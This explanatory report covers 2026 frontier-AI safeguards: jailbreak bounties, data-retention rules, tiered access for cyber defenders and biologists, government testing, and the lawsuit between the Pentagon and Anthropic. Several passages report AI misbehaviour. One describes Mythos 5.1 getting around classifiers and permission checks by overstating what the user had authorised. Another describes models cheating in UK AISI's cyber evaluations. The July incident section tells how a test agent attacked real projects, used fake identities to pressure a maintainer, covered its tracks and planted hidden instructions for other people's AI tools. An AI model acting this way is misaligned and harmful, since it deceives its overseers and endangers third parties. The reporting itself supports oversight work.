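Anthropic expects people to find some jailbreaks. It aims to make serious ones so slow and costly to develop that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them widely. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards.

Before the June launch, Anthropic offered outside researchers rewards for breaking Fable 5's safeguards. They spent more than 1,000 hours trying and found no universal jailbreak. Other outside teams also failed to find one for long tasks. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing, and the other teams' results don't show that an attacker with more time would fail.

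Another partner sent Fable 5 harmful single-message requests about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences. The model complied with none, even when the partner applied 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Its safeguards were the most robust of any model in the comparison. This is good evidence that the safeguards prevent casual misuse, but weaker evidence that they stop skilled attackers, who can invent their own techniques and spread a task over many messages.

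The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the US Commerce Department, examined the cyber safeguards before and after the July update. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both versions were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic also says it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, though less severe ones may exist. The company and its partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are drafting a scale that rates a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it.

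Most of these findings come from outside testers, but Anthropic published them in its own documents. The company also disclosed that, while its staff were using Mythos 5.1, it had caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic found this behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored and judged that the model was trying to finish its task. A classifier designed only to detect malicious users could miss this behaviour.

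### Storing conversations for 30 days

Anthropic's 30-day storage rule took effect with the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An attacker can split a job among several accounts, or pose as a legitimate company using stolen login details. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that a developer can't reliably catch this by checking each exchange and immediately deleting the text. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless it is needed for a safety investigation or must be kept by law. Anthropic promised not to train models on this data and to log every time a person looks at it.

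The rule made no difference to individual subscribers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored. It affected organisations with zero-retention agreements, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that it overrode those agreements. The rule also applied to Fable bought through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. An organisation that refused the rule could keep its old terms for older Claude models but couldn't use Fable.

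This was a serious obstacle for a bank or a law firm. Legal and professional rules restrict who may see privileged documents, unpublished financial information or reports on drug safety. Letting another company hold such data can require changing contracts and notifying every client.

OpenAI saw an opening in Anthropic's data-retention requirement. On 19 August it announced that it was testing Private Safety Processing, a system meant to detect misuse across related exchanges without OpenAI keeping customers' data. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the system would send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. Two weeks later, when it launched Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, described this as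 a retreat after pushback from business customers.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards still depends on stored conversations, but customers can keep them in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of this data for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen credentials. They send any warnings straight to the customer, whose staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the text. Each part is optional. Anthropic charges nothing for the service, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage and moving the data, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

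This works well if the threat is a thief with an employee's password, since the company wants to catch the thief too. It works less well if the company's own managers are responsible for the misuse, because they may be the ones who receive the warning.

Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. The temporary exemption for eligible organisations covers their own internal business applications, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, and Anthropic can withdraw it if it finds misuse. In June, Anthropic gave a blind spot as its reason for storing data, but for now it has accepted that blind spot for these customers.

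### Limiting the model itself

OpenAI also combines several layers of protection, but its published tests for GPT-6 Astra focus more on the model's own refusals, which were much more frequent than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When a model refuses more dangerous requests itself, classifiers and account monitoring have fewer to catch. But the skill is still in Astra's weights, as it is in Fable's.

A developer can instead try not to teach a model the skill, and then use lighter safeguards. Anthropic kept cyber tasks out of the training of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Opus 5's classifiers let users search source code for vulnerabilities from launch, several weeks before Fable's did. Opus 5's classifiers still block the generation of exploits, penetration testing (simulated attacks on a system) and the scanning of compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more typical of attackers. Opus 5 also launched without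 the 30-day storage rule.

The omission only partly worked. Opus 5 is still much better at cyber tasks than Opus 4.8, which Anthropic attributes to its greater general ability. On OSS-Fuzz, Anthropic's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities about as successfully as Mythos 5 but was far worse at turning them into exploits. A model that can repair code can probably also find its weaknesses. Writing a working exploit seems to depend more on specialised training, which Opus 5 didn't get.

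This may be why Fable's blocked cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8, although its blocked biology requests now go to Opus 5. If Opus 5 also handled the cyber requests, users would get much of Mythos 5's skill at finding flaws through the model meant to be the safe substitute.

Opus models have not stayed far behind for long. With its safeguards off, the next one, Opus 5.5, beat Mythos 5.1 by three percentage points at rediscovering known vulnerabilities. It also improved enough in biology that Anthropic gave it classifiers similar to Fable 5's, according to the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. When these classifiers flag a question about virology or toxicology, Opus 5 answers it instead of Opus 5.5.

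## Who gets the restricted versions, and how are they vetted?

Restricted versions go mainly to security teams, to organisations that maintain widely used software or run essential services, and to biologists. In April 2026 Anthropic chose the first users itself. Since October, anyone with a paid Claude plan has been able to apply for the lowest tier of its cyber programme by submitting a photo ID and a description of their security work. OpenAI also takes applications from individuals. Both companies require more proof for tiers that offer more help with attacks.

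### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's first restricted tier, Project Glasswing, had no general application process. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named twelve launch partners: Anthropic itself, three cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), three hardware companies (Apple, Broadcom and NVIDIA), three security companies (Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received Mythos Preview, and open-source maintainers could apply for access through a separate programme.

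Anthropic expected the partners to search code for vulnerabilities, examine compiled programs without the source code, secure the devices on their networks, and run penetration tests. It set aside up to $100 million in credits for this work. After the preview period, the model would cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, about three times the price of Mythos 5.2.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, many in industries the first group had barely covered, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose them because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This test favours suppliers whose code many other organisations depend on, including some the public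 has never heard of. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

### The Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program began with one access tier, which loosened cyber safeguards on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), on 6 October the company split the program into three tiers and added Mythos to all of them. Glasswing members moved to the highest tier and did not have to reapply for the models they already used.

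The table summarises the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the help page for applicants. A red team is a group that attacks an organisation's systems with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, and sorting and confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming; building exploits and attack tools | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure; research into the most severe techniques |
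| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Testing firms and in-house red teams | Organisations that test systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login; API keys replaced at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | As for Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
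| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though high demand has caused delays | None |

People applying for themselves, such as independent researchers and bug bounty hunters (who earn rewards by reporting flaws), must have a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Most companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids, need only Defense Access, because their work doesn't usually involve attacking such systems.

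Red Team applicants must prove they do this work professionally. A testing firm can do so with one credential in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. A smaller firm without such a credential can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, publishes information about its services, employs two certified testers, and can show a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. An in-house team must show evidence of its organisation's security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers documents it can check independently, and a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

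Anthropic and the US government jointly review every organisation that applies for Specialized Access. Applicants must show that they have permission to test these systems and list what they can't do with Red Team Access.

The security controls exist because anyone who stole an approved user's login would also get the looser safeguards. An API key is a long password that lets a program use the model, and replacing it every week limits how long a stolen key works. Defense Access will stop allowing long-lived keys on 15 December and will also require phishing-resistant login. Anthropic's software can enforce some of these rules, such as key expiry, but for others, such as background checks, the company relies on the applicant's own statement.

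Anthropic also monitors what approved users do. Members must normally let the company store their data, and its staff can review conversations that automated systems flag. Organisations that already have an exemption from data storage for Fable or Mythos can keep it for internal work. Amazon Bedrock, one of the cloud services that sell Claude, doesn't yet support human review of flagged conversations, so for now the programme accepts only Bedrock customers with an exemption.

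Some uses remain off limits in every tier, including extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. It can also remove organisations that use the programme to serve customers without permission. If an organisation exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users on Anthropic's developer platform, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

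Anthropic may turn down even an honest and competent applicant. An earlier version of the page, from October, lists reasons including the applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because they might pass the capabilities on or use them for other purposes. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

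The original programme was free, according to Mondoo, a security vendor that joined it. Members pay for the models they use. Individuals on the Pro plan must buy extra credits to use Mythos, while Max and Ultra subscribers can spend up to half their weekly allowance on Mythos and Fable together.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI's vetting system, Trusted Access for Cyber, had two levels above the public GPT-5.5 in May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Members at the lower level used the same model with classifiers that blocked less of their defensive work. Members at the higher level could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to refuse fewer security requests. OpenAI did not expect it to be much better at security work than GPT-5.5.

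Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders still found the leading models refused too often. OpenAI responded with two new tiers under Daybreak, its wider project for defenders. Daybreak Blue gives approved users general models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, without the outer filters on cyber requests. Daybreak Red gives them models with specialised cyber training, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

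OpenAI tested how often three of its models would help with advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack or getting around a login. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of them, GPT-5.5-Cyber 57.3%, and GPT-5.6 Sol with its public safeguards 1.5%.

These figures measure how often models refuse requests, so a model that agreed to every request and wrote poor code could score higher than an expert model that usually declined. The requests were also unusually risky, so the 1.5% doesn't mean that Sol refuses nearly all security work.

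Sol's score rose only to 2.0% on Daybreak Blue, where the outer filters are off, so almost all of its refusals on this test come from the model's own training. A developer can quickly turn off a filter for one customer, but it usually has to train another version to change what the model itself refuses. This is why Daybreak Red needs a separate model.

The specialised model did not always score higher on skill tests. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits on ExploitGym, and at finding new flaws and judging their severity. Sol did better on a test that also graded the written report, apparently because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. Sol also scored higher on the standard version of ExploitBench, a harder exploit test, but its lead shrank when both models could take twice as many steps. OpenAI recommends Blue as the starting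 point for most defenders. It has since built GPT-6 Cyber, which appears in Anthropic's comparison table for Mythos 5.2.

OpenAI published its detailed rules for Trusted Access when GPT-5.5 was current. According to its help page, OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use, and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Members may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell their access or build it into products for customers. A large contract with OpenAI doesn't guarantee access to the cyber model.

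Since 1 September, individual members have had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey to keep their access, according to Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members*. Yubico sells such devices and welcomed the rule. A hardware key will not work on a fake website that a criminal has set up to trick people into typing their passwords.

OpenAI also monitors use and requires members to sign legal statements. It encourages them to run its coding agent, Codex, in a mode that checks risky actions before the agent carries them out. This check protects against the model's mistakes as well as misuse by its user, and it matters more when the model has fewer safeguards.

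Google runs its own vetting for the Fairwind Program. Google and Microsoft also sell Claude through their clouds. Their cloud customers can get all three of Anthropic's tiers, but must apply to Anthropic and prove that they control the cloud account.

### One request in every tier

Suppose a hospital hires a small security firm to test its appointment system. A tester reads the source code and suspects that an outsider could open patients' records. To confirm this, the tester wants a proof of concept, a small program that triggers the flaw on a test copy. If it works, the tester also wants to try it on the live system, where other defences might stop it.

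The table applies each developer's published rules to these two requests. In practice, classifiers sometimes block work that a tier allows.

| Access | Proof of concept on a test copy | Attempt on the live system |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable, public | Fable can look for the flaw, but classifiers send exploit writing to an Opus model, which may refuse | Classifiers redirect this too |
| Claude, Defense Access | Allowed, as a way to confirm the flaw | Needs Red Team Access |
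| Claude, Red Team Access | Allowed | Allowed with the hospital's permission |
| Claude, Specialized Access | Allowed, but this job wouldn't justify the tier | Allowed, with the same caveat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | Likely refusal | Likely refusal |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Help with analysis and with testing the fix; the model may refuse to write an exploit | Likely refusal |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Allowed | Allowed with the hospital's permission |

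In May, OpenAI published a demonstration using a similar pair of requests about a known flaw in a popular web framework. The public GPT-5.5 declined to write a proof of concept and offered safer help, such as a tool to check whether a system was running an affected version. With trusted access, the same model wrote a working proof of concept and instructions, but it would not run the code against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber built the tools for a live test and used them to break into a test service.

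The model in this demonstration could not verify whether the user had permission to attack the website. The user supplied a web address, which a criminal could also have supplied. The hospital's permission exists only in a contract that may never be included in the model's input. Users in the higher tier get a riskier answer because OpenAI has vetted them beforehand and can trace what they do afterwards.

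The firm's Anthropic tier covers work only on the firm's own systems, and the appointment system belongs to the hospital. The firm therefore needs a second approval to offer what Anthropic calls a managed service, in which the firm's staff use Claude and give the client only finished work they have reviewed. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. OpenAI's rules let a member test a client's system with explicit permission, as long as the client doesn't get to use the model.

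### Access for biologists

Approval for cyber work doesn't loosen any biology safeguards. Biologists apply separately to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives them Mythos with some safeguards adapted to professional research and the rest left in place. Anthropic set up the programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Mythos 5.1 was then available only to a set of US organisations. By November, life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2.

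The programme is meant for people whose questions the public model still redirects to Opus, such as those designing proteins that bind to disease targets. In Anthropic's tests across 12 targets, nearly half of Mythos 5.1's designs worked in the laboratory, compared with a typical 10–15% in the field.

OpenAI has a biology model called GPT-Rosalind and also runs a special access programme for life science research. Organisations apply through their account representative, so the programme serves existing customers. OpenAI considers each applicant's planned work and its biosafety and security controls. Approved users get more detailed answers on subjects with both helpful and harmful uses, but OpenAI still blocks help with weapons and watches for abuse.

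Biologists are harder to vet than security firms in one respect. A security firm can show a contract in which a system's owner agrees to the test, but nobody can consent on behalf of everyone a dangerous virus might infect. The developer therefore has to judge the laboratory's precautions and the purpose of the research.

### Giving users the results instead of the model

A developer can also let customers use a restricted model's output without giving them direct access to the model. Anthropic did this on 21 August, when it switched scans in Claude Security, its code scanner for Enterprise customers, to Mythos 5. The customer selects some of its own code and gets back a list of findings, each with a category, a severity rating, a confidence rating and a suggested fix. Anthropic charges for the scans as ordinary use.

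According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the risk is highest when a user can steer the model directly. Someone chatting with Mythos could ask for an exploit, rephrase the request after a refusal, and build on each answer. Claude Security customers can't send Mythos such requests. If they then work on a fix interactively, the conversation runs on whichever models their company could already use.

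Some risk remains because a finding shows where a weakness is, which would help an attacker who had obtained someone else's code. Anthropic limits the service to code that the customer owns. The attacker would also have to write the exploit without Mythos, which is much of the work when the flaw is difficult.

The hospital in the example could scan its appointment system this way if it owned the code and had an Enterprise plan. It would learn about the suspected flaw and get a possible patch, but the scan wouldn't replace a test of the live system, where a problem may come from a bad setting or a forgotten account.

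Other companies are building restricted models into their own security products. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, CrowdStrike uses OpenAI's cyber models to assess risks in customers' cloud systems, and Cloudflare combines OpenAI-powered analysis with its own traffic data to propose patches. Ordinary Trusted Access members may not build the models into their products. OpenAI has a separate partner programme for approved security companies, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

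Anthropic has similar limits. It accepts applications for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let customers write their own prompts.

Volunteers who maintain open-source software may not have an Enterprise plan or the time to use one. In *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission*, Anthropic (2026) offered open-source projects regular free scans by its strongest models. The company had already set up a $35 million fund of Claude credits for organisations that help such projects find and fix flaws. It also launched a programme that provides models and on-site engineers to operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks.

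### Do the developers pick winners?

Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but they now also compete on access to models. In June, Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" and described them as a new centre of power in the industry. A firm without access could lose customers to a rival that finds flaws faster, even if its own staff are just as good.

Approved firms can gain a large advantage over competitors whose applications are still pending. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, said that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had failed to complete in weeks of on-and-off attempts. OpenAI chose this comment for its own announcement, so the result is probably not typical.

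Glasswing gave some companies that sell security products a long head start. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks received a Mythos-class model from Anthropic in April, but their smaller rivals could not apply for one through the Cyber Verification Program until October.

Approval also has value as advertising. When Anthropic accepted Mondoo into the original programme, Mondoo told potential customers that this was "a useful signal" and a different kind of credential from a marketing claim. Anthropic had checked who Mondoo was and how it planned to use Claude. It had not tested the quality of Mondoo's products, though a buyer could easily assume it had.

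The developers have several replies. Anthropic chose Glasswing partners by how much damage an attack on their code could do, so large suppliers would rank highly even without any intent to favour them. In June, Anthropic said hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, and it planned to expand access. Four months later, it opened Mythos to applications from individuals and published a list of the evidence that testing firms need. OpenAI also admits individuals and doesn't let customers buy their way in.

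These changes address much of the complaint about ordinary defensive work. A freelance researcher with a passport and a paid plan can now apply for a Mythos model, with a decision due in two days. Red Team Access is harder to get, but a small firm that has been in business for a year and has two certified testers has a realistic chance. A firm that doesn't qualify can still use the public models or download an open-weight model such as Meta's Muse Spark Open.

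The complaint is stronger for products. A start-up can't currently get Anthropic's approval to sell a security assistant built on Mythos that lets customers chat freely, and it needs separate approval for each more limited product. Anthropic sells its own scanner, Claude Security, which may compete with the products it is judging, and OpenAI has a similar one called Codex Security. None of the sources here shows either company rejecting a competitor to protect its own sales. But both have a commercial interest in these decisions, and Anthropic reserves wide discretion to withdraw access later.

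## How do governments test and use these models?

Government testing bodies examine frontier models for dangerous abilities, while armed forces, intelligence agencies and civilian departments buy them for their own work. Both groups often get models with looser safeguards than the public does, because refusals would interfere with their work. The main conflict in 2026 was over military use of Claude. The Pentagon would not accept Anthropic's limits on that use, and by October it had stopped using the model.

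### Testing in the United States

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. It reached its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI on 5 May 2026.

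These agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. Developers may supply versions with some or all safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testing such a version shows what an attacker could do after breaking the safeguards or stealing the weights. CAISI needs the ordinary version, with its safeguards intact, to test how hard they are to break, as it did with Fable 5.

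CAISI has no power to stop a release, even after a bad test result. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported that officials were not blocking releases, although the reviews could affect how and when models came out. CAISI can warn the developer and other parts of the government, but under these agreements the developer decides how to respond. To force a change, the government needs another power, such as the export controls it used in June. Executive Order 14409 has also added a 30-day review for models with strong cyber abilities.

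### Testing in Britain

UK AISI also depends on developers' cooperation. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and it signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025. According to UK AISI, a partnership with Microsoft followed in May 2026 and covers tests of dangerous abilities and of safeguards.

Some developers give UK AISI a model before it is finished. The institute's *Investigating models for misalignment* tested whether a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 would misbehave when it had the chance. In cyber tests, the institute runs AI agents on virtual machines in its own research environment, and as a trusted partner it can turn off the developers' cyber classifiers.

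Test scores can mislead even when no safeguards restrict the model. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the answer in a way the testers didn't intend may look more skilled than it is, so staff have to read records of what it did as well as its score.

The institute can report a bad result to the developer and publish it. On 28 September it announced that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack puts malicious code into software that other people rely on. OpenAI had released Astra more than three weeks earlier, so the finding was useful to customers but came too late to inform the original release decision.

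### The July 2026 testing incident

On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They found that an agent running on Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Within about an hour they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes what the agents had been doing since 25 July.

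The institute had been comparing two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. It had turned off the cyber classifiers and given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, the Mythos 5 agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve its code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent people files containing harmful code and planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools. Another agent posted public offers to collaborate, and later agents found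 and reused the accounts it left behind.

A human maintainer caught the malicious code and rejected it. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included such actions, compared with one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often either model would misbehave elsewhere, because some agents built on what others had left, and most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. The conditions were also unusual, since in some runs an error in the instructions made the agent believe it could not solve the task without going beyond the test. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

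UK AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. In October, the institute published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which replayed the scenario. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, so the behaviour is harder to dismiss as a misunderstanding of the test.

When testers turn off a developer's safeguards, the test environment has to replace them. UK AISI's environment kept the agents out of the institute's other systems, but the internet connection was open and nobody monitored the runs live. The institute is now adding live monitoring and finer controls on network traffic, and staff must justify any internet access. Restricting internet access makes the tests less realistic, because a real attacker could use the whole internet.

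### Versions for government customers

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has had Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security work supplied through Anthropic's partner companies. Much of what the public knows about these models comes from a lawsuit. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, sets out the facts that neither side disputed.

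Claude Gov lacks the public model's blocking classifiers. It has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon were also looser. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those two prohibitions. Once it had supplied the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it could not read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Updating the model meant replacing it entirely, after the Pentagon and the cloud providers had tested the new one. On military systems, Anthropic gave up nearly all the control it has over ordinary API customers and relied on the contract.

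Some government customers use the commercial version of a model rather than a special one. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

Before 2026 the Pentagon appeared to trust Anthropic. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. A month later, Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, announced a deal to offer Claude Gov to all three branches.

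For a time, Claude was the only frontier model approved for classified military systems. One of those systems was the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform the military uses to sort and analyse intelligence. By early May 2026, the Pentagon had signed agreements for classified use with SpaceX, OpenAI, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google.

For unclassified work, military staff use GenAI.mil, which added versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok in August. Government users can have worse access than private subscribers. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one US official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours' work on government systems. GenAI.mil had no API access, and the official could not build agents on it.

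### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms in every AI contract.

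Anthropic thought the law was too weak a limit on surveillance because lawmakers had not written it with AI in mind. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) noted that the Pentagon can already collect a great deal of information about Americans, from social media posts to concealed-carry permits. AI makes this information far easier to use on a large scale. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly for practical reasons. Chief executive Dario Amodei told officials that Claude wasn't reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could kill people.

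The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the law should set the limits. A senior official told Axios that the two prohibited categories had large grey areas, and that it was unworkable to negotiate individual uses with Anthropic or have Claude unexpectedly block some of them (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute think tank after the August ruling, Thayer (2026) similarly argued that a military can't plan with confidence if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

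That concern is reasonable for a tool that soldiers rely on in an operation. But Claude Gov had no outside filter that could block a request, and Anthropic could not interrupt an operation remotely. The main risks to the Pentagon were that the model itself might refuse a request, or that Anthropic might later accuse the Pentagon of breaking the contract.

On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that if the company refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

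The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

Hegseth signed the formal designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk on 3 March. It was the first such designation of an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. Other departments, including State and the Treasury, had already begun to stop using it, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The military still used Claude in the war with Iran after Trump's order, according to Ticong's *Pentagon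 Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (2026).

The government's lawyers later described a much narrower ban than Hegseth had announced. They told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Contractors could even use it as a general tool for writing military software, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

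### Two courts disagree

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Law the Pentagon used | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on buying technology for national-security systems | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 act on supply-chain security |
| First decision | Blocked the measures for the time being, 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation, 8 April |
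| Main ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September |

The Pentagon's case rested largely on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. After Anthropic submitted evidence that it had no access to deployed models, the government argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

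In San Francisco, Judge Lin rejected both versions. The first law concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national-security system, and Lin found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would do this. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Michael had also written the memo one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. Lin granted a permanent injunction but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

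The Washington court was much more willing to defer to the military. In April it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

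The rulings differ partly because they applied different laws, but the courts also disagreed about the Constitution. The Washington majority found that Hegseth had stayed within it, while Lin found violations of two amendments. The Washington ruling supports the Pentagon's restrictions on its own use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It doesn't revive Trump's order to the rest of the government, which Lin's injunction covers.

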